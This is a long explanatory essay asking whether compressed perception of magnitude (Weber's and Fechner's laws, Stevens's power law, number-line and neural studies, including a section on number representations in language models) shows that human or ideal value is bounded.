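# How people represent magnitude, and whether human value is bounded

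## Compression, bounds and the meanings of "value"

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how sensation and judgement change with the physical size of a stimulus, such as the brightness of a lamp. One of its oldest findings is that people notice a given difference more easily between small quantities than between large ones. Someone who can feel that one letter is twenty grams heavier than another will not notice an extra twenty grams in a suitcase. Judgements about money, lives and happiness often show a similar pattern. They grow more slowly than the amounts being judged, so adding a thousand to nothing counts for more than adding it to a million.

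Some writers on ethics and decision theory argue from findings of this kind that what people value has an upper limit, because people sense quantity on a compressed scale. They conclude that a rational agent's values should have an upper limit too. This conclusion affects how an agent should treat a tiny chance of an enormous good. If the value of outcomes has no limit, then for any probability, however small, some prize is large enough to outweigh a modest sure good, whereas if value is limited, no prize is large enough once the probability is sufficiently small.

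People disagree about how to interpret the same sort of curve. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, offers introspection as one ground for bounded values, since improvements to an imagined utopia seem to approach an optimum instead of adding equal amounts forever. By contrast, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, finds "profound incoherence" in the way the worth of a life shrinks as the number of lives at risk goes up.

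### From Weber's law to Fechner's logarithm

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change in a stimulus that a person detects at a set rate, such as half the time. Ernst Heinrich Weber, a nineteenth-century German physiologist, found that for lifted weights this difference is a roughly constant fraction of the weight already in the hand. If a person can just tell 105 grams from 100, the same person can just tell 210 from 200, and needs an extra half-kilogram to notice a change in ten kilograms. With x for the stimulus and Δx for the just-noticeable difference, Weber's law is

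Δx / x = w,

where w, the Weber fraction, is 0.05 in the example.

Gustav Fechner, who published the founding text of psychophysics in 1860, wanted a scale for sensation itself. One way to build it is to count just-noticeable differences. Start from the faintest stimulus a person can detect, x₀. One just-noticeable difference up, the stimulus is x₀(1 + w). Two up, it is x₀(1 + w)², and after n of them it is

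x = x₀(1 + w)ⁿ.

Taking logarithms gives the number of steps between x₀ and x:

n = log(x/x₀) / log(1 + w).

Now count every step as the same amount of sensation, c. The total sensation S is c times n, so

S = K log(x/x₀), where K = c / log(1 + w).

This is Fechner's law. When w is 0.05, a doubling takes about 14 steps from any starting weight, so going from 100 to 200 grams adds as much sensation as going from 10 to 20 kilograms.

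The usual account of Fechner's reasoning replaces the finite steps with infinitesimal ones and integrates, which gives K = c/w instead. Critics called this a contradiction, though the two results differ little for small fractions (20c against 20.5c in the example, with natural logarithms). Dzhafarov and Colonius (2021), in *Fechnerian Scaling*, argue that Fechner instead started from the premise that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio. The logarithm is, up to a constant factor, the only continuous function that turns equal ratios into equal differences. They also point out that any two of the following claims imply the third: Weber's law, this ratio principle, and the postulate that all just-noticeable differences are subjectively equal. Weber's law alone implies neither of the others, so deriving the logarithm always requires a premise about sensation.

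According to *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory* (2014), Daniel Bernoulli had proposed a utility function for money of identical form more than a century before Fechner's law. Fechner thought his own law was more general because it covered all sensations. This similarity probably helps explain why people so easily turn a result about lifted weights into a claim about value.

### The assumption that all steps are equal

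The equal-step assumption is the weak point of the derivation. Weber's law relates two physical quantities: the size of a stimulus and the smallest change in it that a person can detect. The law requires no claim about internal estimates, as *Grasping follows Weber's law* (2022) states explicitly in connection with hand movements. Measuring a just-noticeable difference does not show how much sensation it contains.

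Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, show how open. They treat the internal signal as noisy: the same stimulus produces a somewhat different response each time, scattered around an average. The encoding function is the rule that maps the stimulus to this average. A person detects a change when it shifts the average far enough to stand out from the scatter, so sensitivity at stimulus x is

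D(x) = μ′(x) / σ(x),

where μ′(x) is the slope of a rising encoding function μ and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the noise. Weber's law requires only that D fall in proportion to 1/x. A logarithmic encoding function with constant noise meets the requirement, and this is Fechner's picture. A straight-line encoding function meets it too, if the noise grows in proportion to x. So does the square of a logarithm, with the kind of noise typical of counts of nerve impulses. For any smoothly rising encoding function, in fact, some pattern of noise will reproduce Weber's law exactly.

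Weber's law is also compatible with functions that have a ceiling. For example, μ(x) = x/(x + a), where a is a positive constant, rises towards 1 without reaching it. Weber's law holds for this function if the noise is proportional to ax/(x + a)², which shrinks as x becomes large. Neurons may well not behave this way, although we can't infer that from Weber's law. Zhou and colleagues note that at moderate to high firing rates, the variance of a neuron's response grows roughly as the square of its average.

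Ratings can narrow the choice. In the 1950s S. S. Stevens and other psychologists asked people to put numbers on the intensity of stimuli, and found that the ratings followed power functions, meaning they were proportional to the stimulus raised to some exponent. The exponent was about 0.33 for the brightness of a small target, so ratings grew much more slowly than the light's intensity. It was 3.5 for electric shock to the fingertips, so ratings grew much faster than the current. Stevens took these results as a refutation of Fechner. Zhou and colleagues reconcile the ratings with Weber's law by supposing that ratings track the average internal signal and that noise grows in proportion to that average. Weber's law then holds for any exponent, including those for light and shock. If they are right, we can't infer from a constant Weber fraction that the sensation is compressed.

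Another possibility is that Weber's law arises after the encoding. Penconek (2025), in *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, discusses the hypothesis that the law emerges in the brain circuit that makes the choice, from stimulus intensities that enter the circuit on a linear scale. Psychologists still dispute whether the mental scale for number is logarithmic or linear.

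### Compressive and bounded functions

Even if the scale is compressed, whether it has a ceiling is a separate question. Three mathematical terms help distinguish the two questions. A function is concave if equal increases in the input never add more to the output than earlier ones did. On a graph, a straight line between two points on the curve never passes above the curve. A function is compressive if it keeps rising, but more and more slowly, as the input grows, so a straight line is concave but not compressive. A function is bounded if its output always stays between a finite lower limit and a finite upper limit.

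Neither concavity nor compression implies an upper limit. Here are three compressive functions of a number of lives, N:

| Lives, N | Base-10 logarithm of N | Square root of N | N/(N + 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | about 32 | about 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 9 | about 31,623 | about 0.999 |

Only the function in the last column has an upper bound, which is 1. The logarithm grows very slowly but eventually exceeds any finite number; it reaches 100 when N is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. The bounded function always increases with N, so its value is higher for a billion and one lives than for a billion, and having a bound does not entail indifference to more lives. An unbounded function need not give infinite values, since the logarithm and square root of any finite number are finite.

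Figures from a limited range are a poor guide to what happens beyond it. Between 1,000 and 10,000 lives, the function with the ceiling is almost a straight line, so multiplying the lives by ten multiplies the value by 9.9. Judgements over such a range neither rule out a ceiling far above it when they look proportional nor establish one when they look compressed.

When thresholds are added up by Fechner's method, small differences in the shape of the threshold curve can change the result a great deal. In *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, Worsley, Schroeder and Dixit (2025) pooled 40 estimates of how fast discrimination worsens as stimuli grow, from 29 non-human animal species, including roundworms and mammals. They measured this with an exponent, k, where the just-noticeable difference grows roughly as the stimulus raised to the power k. Weber's law holds at k = 1, and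 only absolute differences count at k = 0. The average was 0.96, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.29, so Weber's law describes the average fairly well, but individual data sets departed widely from it. Thirteen fitted the law approximately, eight had an exponent between 0 and 1, ten had one above 1, and in three discrimination improved as the stimuli grew.

If thresholds grow as a power of stimulus intensity, integrating them as Fechner did gives a scale that has a ceiling only when the exponent is above 1. Below 1 the scale is a power function and at exactly 1 it is a logarithm, both without limit. Above 1 the integral levels off at a finite value. Counting the steps one by one gives no ceiling even then, because above any stimulus there is always another just-noticeable difference, however far off. The two methods give different results because integration is a valid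 way to add up thresholds only where the Weber fraction is constant, an objection that *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) credits to Luce and Edwards in 1958. Because the ceiling depends on the method of addition, it is weak evidence of a limit to sensation, let alone to value.

### Four things called "value"

The curves so far describe sensations, but the inference ends with a claim about what an agent ought to want. In the steps between, "value" has at least four meanings.

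The internal signal is the output of the encoding function, which is the average response that a quantity produces in a nervous system. The signal has physical limits because a neuron can fire only so fast. But those limits need not apply to the quantity it represents, just as the lengths of two numerals need not be proportional to the numbers they represent. The numeral for a billion has ten digits and the numeral for a thousand has four, but a billion is a million times as large as a thousand.

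The expressed judgement is the answer a person gives when asked how large, bad or valuable something is. It may be a rating, a sum of money or a vote for one programme over another. Its units depend on the question, and some response scales have a maximum, so a catastrophe rated from 0 to 10 cannot score above 10 however bad it is.

Decision utility belongs to the theory of choice under risk. Suppose an option leads to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its expected utility is the sum

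p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …,

and according to expected utility theory a rational agent prefers the option with the highest sum. The numbers u need not measure pleasure or anything else that the agent feels. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles. The preferences do not run in circles. Where one gamble is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between. And mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

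Decision utility, including any bound on it, is defined by the gambles between which an agent is indifferent. Suppose an agent must choose between saving a million lives for certain and a gamble that saves a billion with probability p and a thousand otherwise. An agent whose decision utility is the square root of N, the number of lives saved, is indifferent when p is about 3 per cent. An agent with a logarithmic utility is indifferent at one half, because the base-10 logarithm of a million, 6, is midway between those of a thousand and a billion, 3 and 9. An agent with the bounded utility N/(N + 1,000,000) is also indifferent at one half, so only a larger prize can distinguish these two functions. For a trillion lives, the logarithmic agent accepts a probability of one in three, and for a number of lives written as 1 followed by 303 zeros, one in a hundred. The agent with the bounded utility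 never accepts less than about 49.95 per cent, however large the prize.

These choices determine u except for its zero and its unit. Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, changes every expected utility E to aE + b and keeps the gambles in the same order. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in their zero and the size of a degree, so they agree on how many times larger one rise in temperature is than another. It therefore makes no sense to call one outcome twice as valuable as another before choosing a zero. *No Easy Eutopia*, published by the research organisation Forethought, sets human extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. On that scale, a future is worth less than 0.5 if an even gamble between a best feasible future and extinction is better than having that future for certain. The 1 sets the unit and does not limit how valuable a future can be. Forethought reserves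 "bounded" for views on which no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of positive value.

Stretching or shifting a bounded function leaves it bounded, so the choice of zero and unit doesn't affect whether a bound exists. A more drastic relabelling can add or remove a bound even when it preserves the ranking. The three columns of the table rank every number of lives identically, yet only one has a ceiling. Saying that an agent's values are bounded is therefore meaningless if we know only how the agent ranks sure outcomes. We also need to know how the agent ranks gambles, or have some other way to compare the sizes of differences in value. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks whether there could be an infinite series of ever better states, with the same difference in utility between each and the next. If so, utility has no upper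 bound. Philosophers disagree on this, and the paradoxes of unbounded utility that trouble them do not depend on psychology.

The ideal value function is the ranking and weighting of outcomes that an agent should have, rather than the one its judgements display. Forethought's scale is ideal in this sense because it depends on which gambles are better, regardless of which ones people would choose.

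### What each step would need

We need a different argument for each step from a finding about one of these four things to a conclusion about the next.

Linking an internal signal to a judgement requires an account of how people turn internal responses into answers. Zhou and colleagues assume that ratings are proportional to the signal. Earlier researchers assumed that people use one representation to detect changes and another to rate intensities, or that they process a single representation differently in the two tasks. The link between signal and judgement is even looser when no sense organ registers the quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* describes the perception of human deaths as following Weber's law, partly on evidence about how strongly people support a health programme for refugees. But this support expresses a judgement about what to do, not a threshold for detecting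 deaths.

Judgements of magnitude don't determine decision utility, because they don't show what risks a person would accept. Suppose someone rates a flood that kills a thousand people at 8 out of 10 and one that kills a million at 10. We can't infer from these ratings what chance of the larger flood they would accept to prevent the smaller one, and the second rating may be 10 only because the scale ends there. Schwarz warns of a related confusion over the word "utility", which is used for both a person's welfare and whatever motivates their choices. He allows that the two may coincide, but says the claim "does not become true through sloppy use of language" and needs data and argument.

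Decision utility describes what an agent wants, while the ideal value function describes what it should want. Schwarz gives the example of a person whose abusive partner has manipulated her into a strong desire to please. Her choices may serve that desire perfectly well, but she should still have other desires. A bound on the utilities that people reveal might be a similar fault. One reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that a bound at any practical level looks like scope insensitivity, meaning that valuations change little or not at all when the amount of a good changes greatly, while a bound at an astronomical level makes no practical difference. Slovic also criticizes this insensitivity, observing that people protect a single life vigorously when it is the only one in danger, but that the same life loses its value for them when it is one of many. If he is right that this is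 incoherent, an ideal value function with the same curve would contain the same mistake.

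## How the mind scales quantity: logarithmic or linear

The argument that human value is bounded because perception is compressed starts from the claim that the internal signal grows roughly as the logarithm of the external quantity. Weber's law can't establish this, because many combinations of encoding function and noise produce the same just-noticeable differences. Psychologists have looked for better evidence in ratings of intensity, in how people space numbers along a line, and in neurons that respond to number.

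### Stevens's power law

Stevens got his ratings by a method he called magnitude estimation. A person gives a number to a light or tone, then gives each later stimulus a number in proportion, so a tone that seems twice as loud gets a number twice as large. Cardello (1974), in *Reaction time, magnitude estimates, and the psychophysical law*, traces the method to a coffee break at Harvard in 1953. A colleague remarked that Stevens treated people as though they could read values off a loudness scale inside them, and Stevens decided to have people report those values.

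Stevens already had reason to doubt Fechner. Acousticians had adopted the decibel, a logarithmic measure of sound intensity, partly because they expected it to be proportional to loudness. If it were, a tone of 100 decibels would sound twice as loud as a tone of 50, but according to Stevens it sounds forty times as loud.

With x for the intensity of the stimulus and R for the average rating, Stevens's power law is

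R = k xⁿ,

where k depends on the units and the exponent n on the kind of stimulus. Multiplying the stimulus by a factor r multiplies the rating by rⁿ, whether the stimulus was weak or strong to begin with. Stevens expressed this as the principle that equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios. Under Fechner's law, equal ratios produce equal differences.

| Stimulus | Exponent | Effect on the rating of doubling the stimulus | Increase in the stimulus that doubles the rating |
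|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small target | 0.33 | 1.26 times | 8.2 times |
| Length of a line | 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Heaviness | 1.45 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Electric shock to the fingers | 3.5 | 11.3 times | 1.2 times |

Weber found his law using lifted weights, yet people's ratings of heaviness grow faster than the weight, according to the exponent in Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law*. This is another reason not to infer compression from Weber's law. Even where ratings are compressed, that doesn't suggest a ceiling, because a power function with a positive exponent has no upper limit.

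*Psychophysical laws as reflection of mental space properties* (Lubashevsky, 2018) reviews the psychologist Robert Teghtsoonian's explanation for why the exponents differ so much. Teghtsoonian suggested that, in every sense, the strongest sensation people can grade is about thirty times the weakest, and the exponent is whatever fits the physical range of the stimulus into that span. On this rule, the strongest light people can grade, with an exponent of 0.33, is about 35,000 times as intense as the faintest, while the strongest electric current is less than three times the weakest. Donald Laming later analysed a wider collection of data and found that a related constant, which Teghtsoonian took to be the same for all the main senses, varied substantially. Even if Teghtsoonian was right, his limit applies to the strength of sensations, and people don't perceive a sum of money or a number of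 lives through a sense organ.

### Why ratings do not reveal the inner scale

When a person rates a stimulus, it produces an internal signal, which the person then turns into a number. Stevens's interpretation requires this second step to be linear, so that a signal twice as large produces a number twice as large. From the 1950s, several psychologists objected that numbers are quantities too, and that the mind may encode them on a curve of their own. In that case, a rating combines two curves, and the exponent doesn't describe either one alone.

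Donald MacKay and Michel Treisman showed in the 1960s how two logarithmic stages could yield a power law. Suppose a light of intensity x produces the signal a log x. Suppose also that a number R, when a person thinks of it, produces the signal b log R. To rate the light, the person looks for the number whose signal matches the light's:

b log R = a log x, and therefore R = x^(a/b).

This is Stevens's law with the exponent a/b, although both inner signals are logarithmic. An exponent of one third would mean doubling the light moves the signal a third as far as doubling a number does. For electric shock, doubling the current would move the signal three and a half times as far as doubling a number does. In MacKay's version, the brain does the matching with a comparator, which balances the signal from the senses against one the brain generates itself.

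Staddon (1978), in *Theory of Behavioral Power Functions*, made the argument more general. Let z be the sensation, and suppose that small changes in the stimulus and in the response relate to small changes in z by

dx/x = a₁ f(z) dz and dR/R = a₂ f(z) dz,

where a₁ and a₂ are constants and f is any function, provided that it is the same in both equations. Integrating the equations and eliminating z gives a power law with the exponent a₂/a₁. The function f drops out. If f(z) = 1, sensation is a logarithm of the stimulus, and if f(z) = 1/z, it is a power function, but the ratings are identical. Staddon notes that this agrees with a proof published by Phillips in 1964, according to which no power-law model with these two stages can fix the relation between stimulus and sensation.

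Ratings can also rise without limit even if the signals behind them are bounded. Suppose the light produces the signal x^p/(x^p + 1) and the number R produces the signal R^q/(R^q + 1), neither of which ever exceeds 1. The two signals match when x^p = R^q, so the rating is x^(p/q), a power function without any limit. Noise would make such matches unreliable near the ceiling, so this is hardly a realistic model of the eye. But it shows that the combination is logically possible, so we can't use unbounded ratings to argue for or against a bound on the inner scale.

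Stevens replied that we can observe only the stimulus and the response, and that his critics were arguing about intermediate variables that nobody can measure. He also answered them with experiments that used no numbers. In cross-modality matching, a person might adjust a sound until it seems as strong as a light. If ratings of both follow power laws, the matches should follow a power law whose exponent is the ratio of the two exponents, and they do. But Treisman and others pointed out that logarithmic signals lead to the same prediction. Setting a log x equal to b log y gives a power law between light and sound, just as it did between light and number.

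The choice of task also changes the curve. When people sort lights or sounds into equally spaced categories instead of giving proportional numbers, their answers are more compressed. Staddon reports median exponents of 0.13 for brightness and 0.25 for loudness in category judgements, compared with 0.33 and 0.6 in magnitude estimation. Cardello measured four people's reaction times to lights of various intensities and, in separate series, had the same people rate the lights. The reaction times followed a logarithmic function and the ratings a power function. He took this as support for a two-stage model, and such a model would predict this result, but four people is a very small sample.

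Recordings from nerves did not settle the matter, even though they bypass the subject's response. In the studies that Cardello collected, most recordings near the sense organs fitted a logarithm and most recordings deeper in the nervous system fitted a power function, which is consistent with MacKay's comparator. But one research group published data from monkeys as evidence for a logarithm in 1962, then presented the same data as evidence for a power function in 1965.

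### Numbers on a line

Numbers allow a different kind of test because there is an agreed way to space them. In the number-line task, a person sees a line with a number at each end and marks where other numbers belong. Robert Siegler and John Opfer introduced the task into developmental psychology in 2003 to distinguish a linear inner scale, on which noise grows with the number, from a logarithmic one. According to Haman and Patro's summary in *More linear than log?* (2022), the youngest children, aged eight, mostly spaced the numbers logarithmically, and linear spacing became more common with age and knowledge of numbers.

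Later studies found the same shift in younger children on shorter lines. A kindergartner might put 10 near the middle of a line from 0 to 100. On a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, 10 is exactly in the middle, because 10 is ten times 1 and 100 is ten times 10. Children typically change to linear spacing between first and fourth grade, and some take until sixth grade on lines up to 1,000.

The children in these studies had grown up with rulers, lift buttons and picture books, so a more telling comparison needed adults who had not. *Log or Linear?* (Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, 2008) reported one. The researchers tested 33 adults and children of the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Amazon with few number words and little or no formal schooling. Each participant saw a line on a computer screen with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right, and pointed to where they thought other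 quantities belonged on it. The researchers presented these quantities as sets of dots, sequences of tones, or number words in Mundurucu or Portuguese. Participants had only two training trials, both with the end points, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. In a separate block the line ran from 10 to 100 dots.

Most participants put the numbers in order along the line but spaced the small ones farther apart. They placed 3 or 4 in the middle of the interval from 1 to 10, where a linear scale has 5 or 6. This uneven spacing remained in analyses of only the adults, only the people who spoke no Portuguese, or only the eight participants with no schooling. Growing up therefore isn't enough to make the scale linear.

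The American comparison group answered differently depending on the format:

| Quantities presented as | Mundurucu | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 dots | Compressed | Linear |
| 10 to 100 dots | Compressed | Compressed |
| Sequences of tones | Compressed | Compressed |
| Number words in the first language | Compressed | Linear |
| Number words in a second language | Slightly compressed | Linear |

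The Americans' answers were linear when they knew the exact number, either from hearing a number word or from seeing few enough dots to count. When they had to estimate, their answers were compressed too. The most educated Mundurucu spaced Portuguese number words linearly, but they still spaced dots and Mundurucu number words on a compressed scale.

Dehaene and colleagues concluded that the original human intuition of number is logarithmic. Their test is stronger evidence that the scale is compressed than that it is logarithmic. They tested whether adding a logarithmic term to a straight line improved the fit, and other concave curves would probably have improved it too. Participants put the midpoint between 1 and 10 at 3 or 4, which doesn't help much either, because the midpoint is about 3.2 on a logarithmic scale and about 4.3 on a square-root scale.

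The claim that everyone maps numbers onto space is also open to doubt. Some Mundurucu used only the two ends of the line, and Haman and Patro cite work in which Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea consistently did the same.

### The case for a linear code

Jessica Cantlon and three colleagues replied in 2009 that the Mundurucu's answers were compatible with a linear inner scale if the scale has scalar variability, meaning that the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to the number. A person with such a scale might place a number on the line by comparing ratios. Three is three times one, and ten is roughly three times three, so three seems about equally different from both ends and goes in the middle. The answers are then logarithmic even though the average inner signal rises by the same amount with every extra dot.

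Both codes satisfy Weber's law, so simple discrimination tasks can't distinguish them. For example, suppose a person judges which of two sets has more dots by choosing the one that produces the larger signal. Under the logarithmic code, n dots produce an average signal of ln n (the natural logarithm), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 whatever the number. Under the linear code, the average signal is n and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15n. The person errs when the noise reverses the order of the two signals. If the noise in the two signals is independent, the standard deviation of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations.

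| Sets | Gap in the logarithmic code | Noise in that gap | Gap in the linear code | Noise in that gap | Correct answers under either code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 2 | 2.3 | about 80% |
| 100 and 120 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 20 | 23 | about 80% |
| 100 and 102 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 2 | 21 | about 54% |

In the logarithmic code, the step from 100 to 120 is the same size as the step from 10 to 12. In the linear code it is ten times as large, but so is the noise. Either way, a person can tell 100 from 120 as well as 10 from 12, but does hardly better than chance on 100 and 102. The difference between the codes matters considerably for the question of value, because the hundredth item adds less to the inner signal than the tenth under the logarithmic code but the same amount under the linear code, where the person is just less sure how many items there are.

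Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2009), in *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"*, conceded that positions on a line may not reveal the inner scale directly, but raised three objections to the linear account. First, the linear account requires people to judge degrees of similarity finely even between numbers they never confuse, such as 3 and 10. Second, it requires them to have two inner measures, one of similarity and one of distance, and for some reason to have difficulty expressing the second as distance on a line. Third, it doesn't explain the effects of schooling. If educated Mundurucu have always had a linear sense of distance and learned from Portuguese numerals that the task calls for it, it is odd that they don't use it for dots.

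The third objection is the most persuasive, though it doesn't rule out the linear account. People may space number words evenly, as in a school exercise, but place dots by how similar they seem. Dehaene and colleagues find this implausible, but their experiment didn't test it directly.

The two codes differ in the shape of the noise. Under the logarithmic code, the noise is symmetric on a logarithmic axis, so it has a longer right tail on an ordinary axis. With the values in the example, 95 per cent of the signals from 100 dots would correspond to numbers between about 75 and 134 under the logarithmic code, and between about 71 and 129 under the linear code. Such a small difference is hard to detect in behaviour. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the studies that had looked at the shape of the noise by 2009 all favoured the logarithmic code.

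Later evidence from young children favours a linear scale. Haman and Patro had 63 Polish preschoolers, aged three to five, place sets of objects on a line between a set of 1 and a set of 20. A linear function fitted the placements better than a logarithmic one, even among the children who knew least about counting. In a second experiment, with a shorter line, the placements were again closer to linear and their variance was related to the number, as a linear code with scalar variability would produce. Other studies of preschoolers with dots have found logarithmic spacing, but many of them used lines that started at zero. Haman and Patro suggest that young children may not have a clear idea of zero and so shift their answers towards the end they understand, which would look like logarithmic compression. They also doubt that the task measures the inner scale at all, since the answers may reflect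 strategies for turning number into space.

### Neurons tuned to number

The neural evidence is more direct. Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller found cells in the parietal and prefrontal cortex of monkeys that respond to the number of items in view. Each cell has a preferred number and fires less as the number moves away from it. The graph of a cell's firing rate against number, called its tuning curve, is lopsided on a linear axis, with a longer tail towards large numbers. On a logarithmic axis, it is a symmetric bell curve, so a cell that prefers 4 responds about equally to 2 and 8. Dehaene and colleagues compare the arrangement to a slide rule, which covers several orders of magnitude compactly, with the same relative precision throughout.

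These findings favour logarithmic spacing, but they fit poorly with a single signal that climbs towards a maximum. A cell that prefers 4 fires less for 8 than for 4. The population represents a number by which cells are active, and total firing need not grow with the number. A cell's maximum firing rate therefore doesn't limit the numbers that the population can represent. The range of preferred numbers does limit which numbers the cells can tell apart, but this doesn't imply that large numbers matter less.

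### Spacing without growing noise in language models

Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, offer some evidence on whether a system needs a brain's physical limits to space numbers logarithmically. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) examined three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven to eight billion parameters. Cacioli gave the models sentences containing 26 different numbers between 1 and 1,000. For each number, Cacioli extracted the model's hidden states, the lists of values it computes at each layer, and then measured the distances between the hidden states for different numbers.

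Differences between logarithms predicted these distances better than ordinary differences did, in all three models and at every layer in the main analysis. Where the fit was best in the Llama model, the rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.96 for logarithmic spacing and between 0.51 and 0.69 for linear spacing. The logarithmic spacing probably comes from the models' training text. In a sample of six million whole numbers from web pages, small numbers were far more common than large ones. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, a nervous system devotes its limited signalling capacity to the values where precision is most useful, which for frequencies like these means roughly logarithmic spacing. Cacioli did not train models on text with different frequencies, so the link to the training text is a correlation.

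Logarithmic spacing can evidently exist in a system without determining its judgements. The Llama model could compare quantities reliably only when they differed by at least about 20 per cent, which is close to human performance, though the estimate is imprecise. The Mistral model spaced numbers in much the same way but performed at chance when asked which of two written numbers was larger. Cacioli also altered the hidden states along the direction that corresponds to magnitude. At an early layer of the Llama model, this changed the answers about four times as much as alterations in random directions did, but it had almost no effect at the layer where the logarithmic pattern was clearest.

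In a second paper, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) asked whether a model's hidden states vary more for larger numbers. Each number had appeared in five different sentences, so he could measure the spread of its hidden states. If the spread grew in proportion to the number, it would follow a power function with an exponent of 1. In the two Llama models and one Mistral model that he analysed, the exponent was about −0.04, meaning that the spread fell slightly as the numbers grew. After he removed the differences due to the sentences themselves, the exponent was about −0.007. The spread fell more steeply along the direction that corresponds to magnitude.

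The contrast with human perception is smaller than the title suggests. Cacioli measured the spread in the same compressed space as the distances, and a constant spread in a logarithmic space is what Fechner's account of Weber's law requires. Still, nobody could have worked out the spread from the spacing, so researchers have to measure both. The spread closely tracked how often each number occurs in text, probably because common numbers appear in more varied contexts.

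Both papers tested small models, and larger ones may differ. Cacioli's method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth forms of compression. The spread across five sentences is an imperfect measure of noise, because it reflects what the sentences say as well as any imprecision about the number.

### Approximate and exact number in the same person

How long people take to answer may affect which scale they use. In *Fast or Slow?*, Candia, Deprez and colleagues (2015) had 54 students in Zurich place quantities, shown as dots or German number words, on a line from 0 to 130. The researchers asked for quick answers but set no time limit. They then separated the students who had mostly answered within 2 seconds for dots and 2.5 seconds for words from those who had mostly taken up to 1.5 seconds longer.

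Slow answers were linear for both dots and words. Fast answers were compressed for dots but linear over the whole line for words. Candia and colleagues suggest that quick estimates reveal a more instinctive scale, which educated people can correct with a little extra time.

The evidence for this is thin. Only 11 people were classed as fast with dots and 13 as fast with words, and since participants set their own pace, the fast and slow groups may have differed in other ways. The compression in the fast answers to dots disappeared when the researchers left out 110, 120 and 130. A true logarithm bends most sharply among the small numbers, so omitting the three largest should have made little difference. With so few data points the disappearance could be chance, but Candia and colleagues think the compression depends on the upper end of the line and not on a fixed inner scale. Among the fast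 answers to words, those for numbers up to 100 curved slightly in the opposite direction, which nobody had predicted.

Other experiments they review are clearer evidence that one person can use both scales. Even educated adults space small sets of dots logarithmically when a second task takes up their attention. In another study, university students reported quantities by squeezing a device that measures grip, striking a bell or using their voices. Their responses to number words were linear by every method, but their responses to dots were logarithmic, even for the small sets that people space linearly when placing them on a line.

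Educated adults have an exact concept of number as well as an approximate sense of it. In the exact concept, each whole number is one more than the number before it, so the step from 99 to 100 is as large as the step from 9 to 10, and there is no largest number. Dehaene and colleagues suspect that people acquire this concept from measuring and from adding and subtracting, and that they keep using the compressed scale for rough estimates, including estimates of prices. The compressed scale is therefore one of several ways people represent number. A person to whom 90 and 100 casualties feel much alike can still subtract, and knows that the difference is ten people. To infer anything about value from compression, we first need evidence that judgements of value rely on the approximate sense.

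## How a nervous system with limited range codes value

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, and each needs a short time to recover before it can fire again. According to *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (Brochard, Daunizeau and Kahnt, 2024), even fast-firing neurons in the cortex can't exceed about 500 or 600 pulses a second. This limit is the basis of the strongest biological argument that value is bounded. If a brain represents how good an outcome is by how fast certain neurons fire, and it has finitely many neurons, the total signal has a maximum.

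Unlike the argument from Weber's law, this one doesn't depend on the exact shape of the encoding function. It also has some direct support. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) cites studies of neurons in the brain's pleasure centres. Their firing rose roughly in line with electrical stimulation at first, then stopped rising however strong the stimulation became.

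So the signal is bounded. The argument needs two more premises to show that decision utility is also bounded. The first is that a given outcome always produces the same signal, so that the top of the scale always stands for the same amount of good. The second is that the agent's choices between gambles depend on the strength of the signal and not on the amount it represents.

### A bounded signal for unlimited amounts

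Suppose that an amount x of some good produces the signal

s(x) = x/(1 + x).

This function stays below 1 but keeps every amount in the correct order, as does the bounded function of lives, N/(N + 1,000,000). It also preserves the amounts themselves, since another part of the system could recover x by computing s/(1 − s).

Noise limits how much of this information the system can use. Suppose each signal carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an agent tries to pick the larger of two amounts by choosing the one with the stronger signal.

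| Amounts compared | Difference between the average signals | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.167 | almost 100% |
| 10 and 20 | 0.043 | 99.9% |
| 100 and 200 | 0.005 | 64% |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 0.0005 | 51% |

The agent can tell 10 from 20 nearly perfectly, but it is almost guessing between 1,000 and 2,000. Taking more readings helps, because independent noise averages out. With about 7,500 readings of each signal, the agent could tell 1,000 from 2,000 as reliably as it tells 10 from 20 with one reading of each. In a real brain, many neurons share some of the noise, so averaging cannot remove all of it.

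If the level of noise is fixed, a scale from 0 to 1 has a limited number of distinguishable grades, which limits how many levels of value a brain can tell apart at one time. But ten grades could represent the numbers from one to ten or the first ten powers of ten.

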